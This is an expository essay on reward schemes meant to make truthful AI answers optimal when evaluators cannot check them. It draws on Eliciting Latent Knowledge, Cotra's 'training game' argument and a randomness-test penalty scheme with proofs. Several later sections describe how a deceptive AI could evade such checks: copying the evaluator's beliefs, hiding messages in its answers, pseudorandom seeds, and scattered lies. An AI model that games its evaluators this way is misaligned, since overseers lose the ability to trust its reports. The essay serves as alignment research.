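# Reward schemes that make truthful answers optimal without checking the answers

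## Rewarding answers that nobody can check

A reward scheme for truthful answers is a rule that scores an AI's answers to questions so that true answers score best. Such a rule is easy to write when the scorer has an answer key, as when a teacher marks a spelling test against a dictionary. It is harder to write when the AI may know the answer but the scorer can't find it out. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, expect this situation to become more common as AI systems grow more capable. In the extreme case, they suggest, people would be like a hunter-gatherer who has to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

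### How a reward for belief pays for falsehood

The evaluator is the person or mechanism that rewards the AI's answers, and it cannot observe all the facts asked about. In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training on rewards, the AI answers, the evaluator returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the AI's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the AI tends to follow a policy (a rule that fixes its answer to each question) that earns high rewards. The algorithm receives only the number, not the evaluator's reason for giving it, so it reinforces a false answer that looked true as strongly as a true answer with the same reward.

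Take a maintenance manager who looks after a hundred lifts. An AI reads the vibration sensor on each motor, and the manager asks of each one whether the main bearing is worn. The AI can tell from the sensor trace. The manager cannot read the trace at all, and knows only that about one motor in ten of this age has a worn bearing. He gives one point for an answer he believes and nothing for an answer he doesn't. Since "sound" is always the better guess, he believes "sound" every time. If ten bearings are in fact worn, an AI that reports each of them correctly earns 90 points. An AI that answers "sound" a hundred times earns 100, and ten lifts go on running with bad bearings. (The figures in this example are invented and come from no source.)

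The manager could pay more finely, in proportion to his belief: 0.9 points for "sound" and 0.1 for "worn". The correct reports then earn 90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 82 points, while a hundred times "sound" earns 90. More generally, let $p$ be the probability he gives to the likelier answer, and suppose that he has the frequencies right. Truth earns $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ per question on average and the likelier answer earns $p$, so truth falls short by

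$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (2p-1)(1-p).$$

The shortfall is zero if he is certain ($p = 1$) or has no idea ($p = 1/2$), and it is largest, at 1/8 of a point, when $p = 3/4$. This formula too was derived for this example, not taken from a source.

The manager was exactly right that one in ten bearings was worn, but truthful reports still did not earn the most, because he gives few points for reporting unlikely facts. If he underestimates how many bearings are worn, truthful reports earn even less. With thirty worn bearings and the same beliefs, they earn 66 points, while the best available policy earns 90. The reward gap is how much more the best available policy earns than the truthful one, which is 24 points in this case.

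### Truth, honesty and two tools from forecasting

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the AI believes. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI that mistakes a plane for a bird and says "It's a bird", which is honest but not truthful. They recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI systems, partly because one can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also warn that if honesty is rewarded, an AI that would gain from a falsehood could come to believe it and so pass the honesty check. When an AI knows the facts, as the lift AI does, its honest answers are also truthful. But truthfulness is easier to check only when someone can compare the answer with the facts, which the lift manager can't do.

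The policy that outscored truthful answering in the lift example is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator thinks most likely. In that example, it answers "sound" all hundred times. Writers in 2021 and 2022 called it the human simulator. It needs a good model of the manager but no knowledge of bearings.

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of ten days is calibrated if it rains on about seven of them, even if she had no idea which seven. The manager in the original example was calibrated in this way, but it did not protect him because he could not tell one motor from another.

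A proper scoring rule scores a stated probability once the outcome is known, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. One such rule gives her a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. If she believes rain has a 70 percent chance and states 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. It would be 0.30 if she stated 1 and 0.25 if she stated 0.5, so she does best to state what she believes.

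The rule requires the outcome, and somebody has to open the motor to learn it. When the manager pays according to his own belief instead, the roles switch. He supplies the probability, and the AI supplies the claimed outcome and can pick whichever pays more.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe, published a general version of the manager's problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People watch the forecast video and judge whether the result is good, but many of the action sequences are far too complicated for them to follow. One sequence might stop a thief,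 while another might let the thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the video still ends with the diamond in place.

The predictor, however, has to predict the video correctly in both cases. To predict that the camera will show a diamond because someone tampered with it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. This representation is the latent knowledge, and the problem is to train the model to report it.

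An obvious method is to add a second output to the model, a reporter that answers questions in words, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do well in this training. The first, the direct translator, converts the predictor's own representation of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might keep track of what occupies each point in space, and the translator would turn this into "the diamond is in the vault" or "the diamond is in a robber's pack". The second, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on the simple cases, where a person concludes correctly. They differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to see, because the simulator then reports that the diamond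 is safe.

Training on labeled simple cases does not favor the translator over the simulator. If the people who label those cases make a mistake, the simulator copies it and the translator does not, so the simulator fits the labels better. If they make no mistakes, both reporters fit perfectly, and the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

More ingenious labels solve only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider an operator who deliberately fools an onlooker and then labels the case correctly, since she knows what she did. This defeats a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that draws the best conclusions anyone could draw with human concepts, which would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. They also think adding cameras is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it.

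"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method if someone can describe one coherent situation, however improbable, in which it fails. The report therefore shows that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice. It considers only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and sets aside cases where the words are vague.

Anthropic, an AI developer, assembled five test settings for studying the problem in practice. Each pairs a real language model with questions that it often answers dishonestly. Three of the five models had extra training to lie about or conceal something. The aim is to make the answers more honest, or to detect the lies, without labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers to those questions. An evaluator with no answer key faces the same restriction.

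### Cotra's argument that honesty earns less

With perfect labels, the two reporters earn the same reward. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) that in realistic training honesty would earn less. She describes an imaginary company that trains a model named Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with rewards from human judgement. When Alex answers questions, it receives positive reward if the evaluators believe it answered truthfully. Cotra assumes that the company takes only basic and obvious safety measures and that Alex becomes able to do scientific research. She argues that Alex would then understand its own training very well, including the psychology of the people who reward it.

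The evaluators are wrong about some things, and on some of these Alex both knows better and can predict what the evaluators think. In those cases the honest answer predictably earns less reward than the answer the evaluators believe. A policy that is always honest therefore earns less than one that is honest except where honesty lowers its reward, and training pushes toward the second. Cotra calls the second policy "playing the training game". In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more by lying about it or softening it than by saying so. She adds that Alex could gain reward in subtler ways, such as seeming more hardworking than it is or causing harms that people tend to underrate.

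In *Appendices*, the post's companion page, Cotra considers whether better evaluators could fix this. Sixth graders would judge how honestly Alex treats third graders, ninth graders would judge how it treats sixth graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to expect a better-informed judge. She replies that the sequence ends with the best-informed evaluators available, and Alex can work out who they are and play to their errors. Even the finest scholars of the medieval Church would have rewarded the wrong astronomy. She thinks requiring Alex to justify its answers works better in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to produce and decisive, than in economics or policy, where the evidence is much more open to interpretation.

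Cotra also considers whether an AI might end up honest because honesty is simpler, since an honest AI needs one set of beliefs and a deceptive one has to keep a second set. She grants that this could decide the outcome if the honest policy earned almost as much reward as the deceptive one, though she calls it "far from certain". She expects the honest policy to earn "significantly less", because people have large blind spots and biases. Her concession means that the size of this gap matters, and it depends partly on how people choose to give reward.

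The core of this argument needs very few assumptions. The lift manager example shows that rewarding answers for being believed can penalise truth even when the evaluator is well calibrated and the AI is not scheming against anyone. Cotra's further conclusion, that an AI trained this way would probably end by seizing control from humans, needs many more assumptions, and she says she is not confident of it. The argument shows the direction of the gap but not its size, which she does not measure but infers to be large from what people are generally like.

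Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* provides some more recent support for the general tendency. It describes current systems as trying to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims, and calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a label the author offers as speculation.

A reader replied under Cotra's post that allocating reward more cleverly might close most of the gap. The reader proposed asking many questions at once and penalising the answers if they show a simple pattern that is extremely improbable given the evaluator's own beliefs.

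### Three separate questions

For any such scheme, we can ask whether truthful answers earn high reward, whether only truthful answers do, and whether training produces truthful answers. These questions are easy to confuse, and a positive answer to one is often no evidence about the others.

The reward gap measures whether truthful answers earn high reward. The manager's scheme does badly on this measure. A scheme that gave one point for any answer would have a perfect gap of zero, but it would be useless because lies would earn the point too.

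So we also have to ask whether any other strategy earns as much reward as telling the truth. In the vault example, error-free labels on simple cases don't rule this out, because the human simulator scores exactly the same as the direct translator. Cotra makes the same point about Alex. Honesty can tie with the training game only if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward, and even if they tie, it is unclear which of the two Alex would develop. She suspects it would be the training game, but doesn't defend that view in the post.

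Finally, training may not find the policy that earns the most reward. Even if the manager had every motor opened and rewarded only correct reports, a model too weak to read vibration traces would not earn full reward, and a stronger one might settle on a habit that is nearly as good and easier to learn. Training could also stop at an honest policy when a dishonest one would earn slightly more. Cotra thinks it dangerous to rely on this, since gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, would have to fall short of the highest-reward policy in precisely the way its designers want.

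## The 2022 proposal and the proof that truthful answers pass

The comment under Cotra's 2022 post, which proposes a way to narrow the reward gap, is a few paragraphs long and contains no numbers and no proof, but its central idea is definite enough to prove. (The 1,000-question example below and all its figures come from no source.)

### An evaluator whose beliefs fit the world

The commenter starts from an assumption they call unrealistic. The evaluator has a well-calibrated probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and the actual state is drawn at random from that distribution. The AI knows which state was drawn, but the evaluator knows only the distribution.

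For a fixed list of questions, each state of the world determines an answer vector, the complete list of answers to those questions. The evaluator's beliefs therefore give a probability $P(a)$ to every possible answer vector $a$. Under the assumption, the true answer vector is a draw from $P$.

Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent on each of 1,000 yes/no questions and treats the questions as independent, so learning one answer would not change its view of any other. It expects about 700 of the true answers to be yes but cannot tell which ones. The number of yeses has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from 700) of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 14.5$.

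The assumption covers whole answer vectors, not just single questions. A second evaluator might also give 70 percent to every "yes", but because she thinks it equally likely that 60 percent or 80 percent of all the answers are yes. The two evaluators agree about each question taken alone. But the first is almost certain that the number of yeses lies between 600 and 800, while the second thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that it falls outside that range. An answer vector with 810 yeses would therefore astonish the first evaluator but not the second.

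### The reward that the commenter rejects

The most naive scheme, according to the commenter, makes the AI's loss depend on the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to its answers, so that likelier answers lose less. Measured in bits, the loss is $-\log_2 P(a)$, which goes up by one each time the probability halves. In the example, a "yes" costs 0.5146 bits and a "no" costs 1.7370. An AI that answers "yes" every time loses about 515 bits. A truthful AI gives about 700 yeses and 300 noes, and it loses

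$$700 \times 0.5146 + 300 \times 1.7370 \approx 881 \text{ bits}.$$

Answering truthfully scores about 367 bits worse than always answering "yes." Each true "no" scores 1.22 bits worse than a false "yes" would have, and there are about 300 of them. The truthful AI could tie only if all 1,000 true answers were yes. The lift manager had the same problem with a different formula, and the evaluator's good calibration doesn't help here either.

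### Penalising simple patterns that are very improbable

In the commenter's alternative, the evaluator asks many questions and looks at the answers together as one vector. It penalises every vector with a property that is both simple to describe and extremely unlikely under the evaluator's distribution.

The comment gives failing a calibration test as an example of such a property. With the 1,000 questions, the evaluator could count the yeses and penalise any vector with fewer than 600 or more than 800. Always answering "yes" gives 1,000, more than twenty standard deviations above the expected number, so it is penalised. The true answers fall outside the range less than once in a hundred billion draws. Truthful answers therefore do better than always saying "yes", the reverse of the result under the log-probability reward.

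For this to work, the penalty has to replace the log-probability reward. If the evaluator kept the old loss and added a heavy penalty for counts outside the range, the best policy would answer "yes" exactly 800 times, at the edge of the allowed range. It would lose about 759 bits, which is 122 bits less than truthful answers would lose. So the evaluator has to give the same reward to all vectors that have none of the penalised properties, even if it considers some much more likely than others.

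Real questions would not all have the same probability, but the evaluator can run a separate count for each probability. For example, it might give each question in one group a 70 percent chance of a yes and each question in another group of 500 a 90 percent chance. In the second group, the expected count is 450 yeses, with a standard deviation of 6.7.

An AI can pass a single count without knowing any of the answers. It could answer "yes" to the first 700 questions and "no" to the other 300, which gives a perfect total. But the first 500 answers would then all be yes, where the evaluator expects about 350, so a second count on the first half catches this policy. An AI could also repeat a block of seven yeses and three noes a hundred times, which would pass a count on any long stretch of questions. But "the answers repeat every ten questions" is a short description, and the evaluator gives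 that property a probability of about $2^{-515}$. The commenter expects other simple strategies to fail too, because each probably has some penalised property.

The number of questions matters because few patterns of answers are improbable in a short list. If an evaluator asked ten questions, all ten true answers would be yes about once in 35 times, so the evaluator would have little reason to object to ten yeses.

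### Why the property has to be simple

The condition about simplicity is needed because every answer vector is improbable. In the example, even the likeliest vector, a thousand yeses, has a probability of about 1 in $10^{155}$, and the true vector is typically far less likely, at about $2^{-881}$. If the scheme penalised everything improbable, the evaluator could object that any exact list of answers, including the true one, was astronomically unlikely in advance.

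This is an old puzzle in probability theory. *Randomness*, a text on the mathematics of random sequences, compares a sequence made by flipping a quarter with a very regular one that runs 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence if they are the same length. Classical probability theory can't express the idea that only the first is random, because it deals only in expectations over the whole set of possible outcomes. The solution in *Randomness* is to measure a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reconstructs it. The regular sequence has a short program, and a sequence of coin flips almost certainly doesn't.

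Simplicity helps the evaluator because short descriptions are scarce. There are only $2^{20}$ strings of 20 bits, or about a million, so they can describe at most about a million properties. An evaluator can penalise a million properties and still rarely penalise truthful answers, provided each property is improbable enough. But there are $2^{1000}$ answer vectors, and most of them have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. So for most vectors, "being exactly this vector" is a very improbable property but not a simple one.

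The evaluator also has to fix the language of descriptions before the answers arrive. Otherwise "the answers I have just received" would be a short description of any vector.

### The proof

A false alarm is a penalty that falls on truthful answers. Let $d$ be the highest probability of a false alarm that the evaluator is willing to accept. Let $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ be the properties it can describe, and let $L_i$ be the length in bits of the description of $S_i$. The evaluator penalises $S_i$ only if

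$$P(S_i) < d \cdot 2^{-L_i}.$$

So a property with a longer description must be more improbable to be penalised, and each extra bit of description halves the probability threshold. The claim is that the true answer vector then has a penalised property with probability less than $d$.

The proof uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. This holds whether or not the events are independent. Adding up over the penalised properties gives

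$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \sum_i P(S_i) < d \sum_i 2^{-L_i} \le d.$$

The last step requires the sum of the $2^{-L_i}$ to be at most 1. If the evaluator used both one-bit strings and all four two-bit strings, the sum would be 2. The sum is at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of a different one. If someone flips a fair coin and writes down 0 or 1 each time until the digits spell a complete description, a description of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$, because no shorter description can end the flipping early. Only one description can come up in each run, because the flipping stops at the first, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

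The simplest language of this kind is a numbered list. Suppose the evaluator writes down $2^{20}$ properties in advance and refers to each by its number in 20 binary digits. With $d$ at 1 percent, the threshold is $0.01 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 1 in 100 million. The probability of fewer than 600 or more than 800 yeses is well below that. Since all the descriptions have equal length, the evaluator divides its tolerance for false alarms equally among about a million tests. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction and use it when they check many hypotheses on one set of data.

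Checking a million patterns makes the evaluator only moderately less sensitive to each one. If the count of yeses were the only test, the evaluator could penalise any count more than about 37 away from 700 and keep false alarms under 1 percent. When the count is one test among a million, the evaluator can penalise only counts about 85 or more away. The range of unpenalised counts roughly doubles, but a thousand yeses is still far outside it.

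The lift manager has a harder time, because he has fewer questions and more lopsided odds. Suppose he treats his hundred motors as independent, each with a 10 percent chance of a worn bearing. The probability that all hundred are sound is then $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. That is too high for a list of a million tests to rule out, so an AI that reported "sound" every time would pass. He could catch it by using a list of only a hundred tests, where the threshold is 1 in 10,000, or by keeping the million tests and covering 176 lifts instead of a hundred.

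The proof also bounds the reward gap. If each penalised property subtracts $c$ points, the truthful policy loses less than $dc$ points on average over draws from $P$. This holds even if several penalties fall on the same vector, because expected penalties add up just as the probabilities did. No policy can do better than losing no points, so the truthful policy falls short of the highest possible reward by at most 1 percent of a single penalty. Always answering "yes" incurs at least one full penalty.

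The proof holds even if the AI knows the tests, so the evaluator could publish the entire list without making the true answers more likely to fail. But the proof assumes nothing about the true answers except that they are drawn from $P$, so a posterior sampler, which makes up its answers by drawing them at random from $P$, passes just as often.

### Where the assumption breaks

The commenter says the scheme doesn't work in real life because the state of the world isn't a random draw from human beliefs. The true answers may have a property that the evaluator wrongly considers almost impossible, so the guarantee no longer holds as stated. The commenter thinks human biases make it harder, but not necessarily impossible, to bring truthful answers close to the highest reward. The commenter mentions training only on questions where people are extremely confident as one way around the problem, but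 also questions whether gradient descent would find the truthful policy anyway.

Cotra agreed that the problem doesn't look obviously impossible. She said she had meant only that the gap is big under the naive training described in her post. She listed other ways to narrow it, including AI assistants for the evaluators, debates between AIs, and asking different versions of an AI the same question to see whether their answers are consistent. But she thought that policies that are at least sometimes dishonest would probably still earn more reward than honest ones.

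Neither of them said how wrong the evaluator's distribution could be before truthful answers stop being optimal. The proof doesn't settle this either, because it takes $P$ as given and bounds only how often a draw from $P$ fails.

### Martin-Löf's tests

Mathematicians worked for decades on a closely related scheme because they wanted to define what makes a single sequence random. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) traces the attempt to Richard von Mises, who suggested at the beginning of the twentieth century that probability theory should rest on individual random sequences, each of which he called a *Kollektiv*. In a Kollektiv of coin flips, the share of heads approaches a limit, and it approaches the same limit in any subsequence selected by an allowed rule. The evaluator's counts are similar in that, if 70 percent of all the answers should be yes, then so should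 about 70 percent of the first half, or of the odd-numbered ones.

Von Mises did not say precisely which rules for selecting a subsequence were allowed. Wald, Ville and Church made the theory rigorous in the 1930s, and Church was the first to define a random sequence precisely, according to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*. The link to complexity followed in the 1960s and 1970s.

The definition in general use today comes from the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, who published it in 1966. By his definition, a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test of a very broad kind. Each test has levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and failing at a higher level is more serious. The sequences that fail at level $m$ must have a total probability of at most $2^{-m}$, and a computer program must be able to list the failures one after another.

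Calude and Chitescu give a version for finite strings. Over an alphabet of $p$ letters, fewer than $p^{\,n-m}/(p-1)$ of the strings of length $n$ may fail at level $m$. With two letters, "yes" and "no", this means fewer than one in $2^m$ of the strings. The critical level of a string is the highest level at which it fails, or zero if it never fails. An evaluator who considered every question a coin toss could use such a test directly. Penalising every answer vector with a critical level of 7 or more would cause false alarms less than once in 128 times.

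Martin-Löf also proved that one universal test detects whatever any other test detects. With the tests numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a string fails the universal test at level $m$ if, for some $i$, it fails test $i$ at level $m + i$. Test 1 contributes a probability of at most $2^{-(m+1)}$, test 2 at most $2^{-(m+2)}$, and so on, so the probability of failing the universal test at level $m$ is at most $2^{-m}$. A failure on test $i$ counts for $i$ levels less on the universal test.

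The commenter's penalty has the same structure. Martin-Löf requires $i$ extra levels from the $i$-th test, and the evaluator requires $L$ extra bits of improbability from a property whose description is $L$ bits long, with $2^{-m}$ in the role of $d$. The main difference is that Martin-Löf was defining randomness for infinite sequences, where a fixed penalty of a few levels makes no difference in the end, while an evaluator with 1,000 answers has to account for it.

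### One number for all the tests

In later work on the same theory, a quantity called randomness deficiency combines all possible tests into a single score. Let $K(a|P)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the answer vector $a$ when it receives $P$ as input, in a programming language where no program is the beginning of another. The randomness deficiency of $a$ is

$$\delta(a|P) = -\log_2 P(a) - K(a|P).$$

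The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to encode $a$ using the most efficient code for draws from $P$. The second is the number needed when the encoding can exploit every pattern in $a$. A large difference means that the vector contains some regularity that would be unexpected in a draw from $P$.

For a thousand yeses, the first term is 515. A program that prints the most likely answer to every question is very short once $P$ is available. If it takes 30 bits, the deficiency is 485. The same program works for any other distribution, so an evaluation simulator has a high deficiency whenever the evaluator is seriously unsure about many questions. The true answers usually have a first term of around 881, but normally no program much shorter than 881 bits prints them, so the two terms nearly cancel.

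A draw from $P$ rarely has a high deficiency, and the proof takes only a few lines. If $\delta(a|P) \ge m$, then rearranging the definition gives

$$P(a) \le 2^{-m} \cdot 2^{-K(a|P)}.$$

If we sum both sides over all vectors with a deficiency of at least $m$, the left side becomes the probability of drawing one of them from $P$. On the right, the terms $2^{-K(a|P)}$ add up to at most 1 by the same coin-flipping argument as before, since different vectors have different shortest programs. The probability is therefore at most $2^{-m}$, so an evaluator who penalises every deficiency of 7 or more has a false-alarm rate below 1 percent.

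This also confirms the commenter's expectation about simple strategies. No answer vector in the example has a probability above $2^{-515}$, so any vector that a program of 507 bits or fewer can print has a deficiency of at least 7. At eight bits per character, 507 bits is about one line of typing, so any strategy for filling in the thousand answers that can be written in one line of the chosen language would incur the penalty.

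The deficiency also reflects properties such as the count of yeses. If a vector has a property $S$ that can be described in $L$ bits, one can specify the vector by stating the property and then saying which of the vectors with that property it is. The second part takes about $-\log_2 [P(a)/P(S)]$ bits. Subtracting both parts from $-\log_2 P(a)$ shows that the deficiency is at least $-\log_2 P(S) - L$, minus a constant that depends on the programming language. For the property of having fewer than 600 or more than 800 yeses, $-\log_2 P(S)$ is about 37. If describing this property takes 20 bits, every vector that has it has a deficiency of at least 17 minus the constant.

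### Why a real scheme needs a fixed list

No program can compute $K$. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute $K$ for each, and print the first whose shortest program is more than a billion bits long. But then a short program would print that string, which is a contradiction.

An evaluator can approach $K$ from above by running more and more programs and keeping the shortest one found so far that prints the vector. It can show that an answer vector has a high deficiency by finding a short program for it, but it can't in general show that the deficiency is low, because a shorter program might still turn up. The constant that depends on the programming language is a second obstacle. It may be hundreds of bits in an ordinary language, which is a lot when the answer vector is only 1,000 bits long.

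So any real scheme has to use a fixed list of tests or a fixed compression program. Suppose a compressor with access to $P$ stores the vector $a$ in $C(a)$ bits. The evaluator can then penalise every vector for which $-\log_2 P(a) - C(a)$ is at least 7. If different vectors have different compressed files and no compressed file is the beginning of another, the proof still works with $C$ in place of $K$, and the truthful policy is as safe as it was with the uncomputable version.

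The evaluator does catch fewer of the other policies, because a vector can have a short description that no test on the list detects and no practical compressor finds. For example, an AI could take the decimal digits of pi in order and answer "yes" for 0 to 6 and "no" for 7, 8 and 9. A short program prints these answers, so their deficiency is several hundred bits, but as far as anyone knows they would pass an ordinary list of statistical tests.

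## Why untruthful answers can pass as well

An AI that copies its answers from the digits of pi passes an ordinary list of tests, but only because nobody put pi on the list. Other untruthful policies would pass even if the evaluator could penalise every short description of something very improbable. The union-bound proof guarantees that true answers rarely incur a penalty, and this leaves room for an enormous number of false ones. (The calculations below about the 1,000 questions and the lifts come from no source.)

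With 1,000 independent questions at 70 percent each, the evaluator's distribution puts nearly all its probability on about $2^{881}$ answer vectors, each with a probability of roughly $2^{-881}$. The penalised properties together cover less than 1 percent of the probability, so almost all of these vectors earn the full reward, although only one of them is true.

Choosing better properties can't change this. Take any reward that the evaluator computes from the answers and its own information, and suppose true answers earn the full amount 99 percent of the time. To the evaluator, the true vector is a random draw from its distribution, so the vectors that earn the full amount must have a total probability of 99 percent. The evaluator lacks the roughly 881 bits of information about the world needed to pick out the true one.

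### Answers drawn from the evaluator's own beliefs

A posterior sampler draws a whole answer vector from the evaluator's distribution given whatever the evaluator can observe. Under the proof's assumption, it passes as often as truthful answers do and earns the same reward on average.

The sampler's answers are worthless, however. On a 70 percent question it answers "yes" 70 percent of the time, whatever the truth is, so it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or about 580 times in 1,000. An AI that always answers "yes" is right about 700 times, but the scheme penalises it and passes the sampler. An evaluator who believed the sampler would be right less often than one who relied on its own best guesses.

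The sampler can even earn slightly more than the truthful policy. If it knows the tests, it can redraw whenever its answer has a penalised property, so it never loses a point. The truthful policy has to report the facts even when they have a penalised property, so it loses up to 1 percent of a penalty on average.

### Varied answers and the 2022 prize contest

The same policy appeared in a contest to solve the vault problem, where a reporter must reveal what a predictor represents about a diamond and a camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe 197 proposals, mostly sorted by the counterexamples that defeat them.

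When someone hacks the camera and steals the diamond, a direct translator changes its answers but a human simulator doesn't. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance by being harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed. The reporter works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but are unrelated to what that state represents. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, then so is this kind of sampling. This also means that a posterior sampler needs no separate source of randomness, because the AI's own internal state varies enough from case to case.

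A natural fix is to reward only useful variation. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets a higher reward if the answers help. If the second AI has limited computing power, a naive sampler should do badly, because working out the seed from the sampler's answers could be very hard.

But a reporter can be useful to another machine without being truthful. It could hide a message in its choice of words, or answer the questions that people are unsure about according to an arbitrary code. A thousand unconstrained yes/no answers can carry 1,000 bits, while the true answers in the running example carry only about 881, so the code would be more useful than the truth. The 2022 scheme offers some protection here, because an efficient code would produce about 500 yeses and the evaluator penalises anything under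 600.

Entrants proposed similar restrictions. They would strip the wording out of the answers or use questions with few possible answers, and require the answers to be consistent with one another so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could hide its message in the choice of one complete, plausible world. It granted that this might be too hard to compute in many cases, and it gave prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated. But hiding a message is easy in the 1,000-question example. A program that compresses typical answer vectors into about 881 bits can be run backwards to turn any 881-bit message into answers that look like a draw from the evaluator's distribution.

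The answers to real questions constrain each other more, but some can usually still be changed without contradicting the rest. In the extreme case, a question about the dark side of the moon has no bearing on any other answer. An evaluator can leave out such questions, but it's harder to leave out whether a camera was hacked, or the details of the possible hack, which the video doesn't settle.

Some entrants instead wanted the answers to be useful to a person, for example in predicting later video. This favours a human simulator over a truthful reporter. The simulator already uses the predicted video to work out what the person would conclude, so its answers fit the person's way of predicting better than true answers do.

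### Consistency between different cases

The evaluator's distribution covers whole answer vectors, so the 2022 scheme already penalises many inconsistencies. A posterior sampler avoids them by drawing all its answers together. But its answers can reveal that it is sampling if the evaluator is wrong about something the evaluator can later observe.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI stops him. Across all the AI's plans, there is a 1 percent chance that it stops him and a 1 percent chance that it tampers with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans have a feature that people notice but consider harmless, and this feature raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. The diamond looks safe about half the time after such plans, though people expected it to look safe only 2 percent of the time.

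Each time the diamond looks safe, a person who doesn't understand the feature thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. A reporter that draws on this person's beliefs will therefore report tampering after about 25 percent of these plans and a safe diamond after another 25 percent. It will report both after less than 1 percent of plans, compared with about 6 percent if the two reports were independent. A direct translator reports tampering after 49 percent and a safe diamond after 1 percent, and its two reports are uncorrelated. An evaluator could penalise the unexplained negative correlation in the first reporter's answers.

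A dishonest reporter could look for such correlations in its planned answers and adjust them to cancel the correlations. This requires information about the direction of people's errors, and extracting it from the full predictor might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model only twice the size of the human one could reveal many of the errors, which would take comparatively little computation if the predictor were a trillion times larger. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. They also call their argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some check could make honesty require much less computation than cheating.

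### Answers from a short seed

A sampler needs about 881 random bits for 1,000 answers. With a pseudorandom generator, a standard tool in cryptography, it needs far fewer. The generator is a short program that stretches a seed of, say, 128 random bits into a string of any practical length, which no test can distinguish from coin flips in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although everyday encryption depends on the assumption that they do. An AI could choose a seed and use the generator's output instead of dice to draw its answers from the evaluator's distribution.

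In principle the evaluator should penalise these answers. The generator has $2^{128}$ seeds, so it can produce at most $2^{128}$ answer vectors, each with a probability of at most $2^{-515}$. The property "some seed of this generator produces these answers" therefore has a probability of at most $2^{-387}$. If the property takes 300 bits to describe, this is well below the penalty threshold of about $2^{-307}$.

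In practice the evaluator would have to find out whether any seed produces the answers it received. Trying every seed would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. The evaluator only had to think of the pi trick to add it to the list, but it can't run this test even if it knows exactly which generator the AI uses.

The evaluator can't find a cleverer test either, provided the AI can sample quickly from the evaluator's distribution. If a reward rule that was fast enough to use gave noticeably lower rewards to pseudorandom answers than to random ones, it would provide a fast way to tell the generator's output from coin flips, and by assumption none exists.

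Repeating a question doesn't help either. A sampler would contradict itself if it made new random draws each time, but it can compute each draw from the seed and the question, so its answer stays the same. It isn't obvious that training would ever produce a policy this contrived. Still, the generator shows that any workable list of tests is weaker than the ideal scheme, even against a trick the evaluator knows about.

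### One lie among a thousand answers

Suppose an AI answers 999 questions truthfully and always answers "yes" to the remaining one. This changes the count of yeses by at most one, and the count has a standard deviation of 14.5.

Tests other than counts barely detect the lie either. This AI always answers "yes" to the chosen question and answers the other 999 truthfully. It gives the same answer vector whether the true answer to the chosen question is "yes" or "no", so each vector it can give comes up $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times as often as under the evaluator's distribution. Its answers are therefore at most 1.43 times as likely as truthful ones to have any of the penalised properties. If truthful answers incur a penalty less than 1 percent of the time, this AI incurs one less than 1.43 percent of the time, even under the ideal scheme that checks every short description.

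The evaluator's list of a million properties might include "every answer in this group is yes" for various groups of questions. The probability of that property falls below the threshold of about 1 in 100 million only when the group has at least 52 questions. So an AI could answer "yes" to 51 related questions regardless of the truth without the pattern standing out, and about 15 of those answers would be false.

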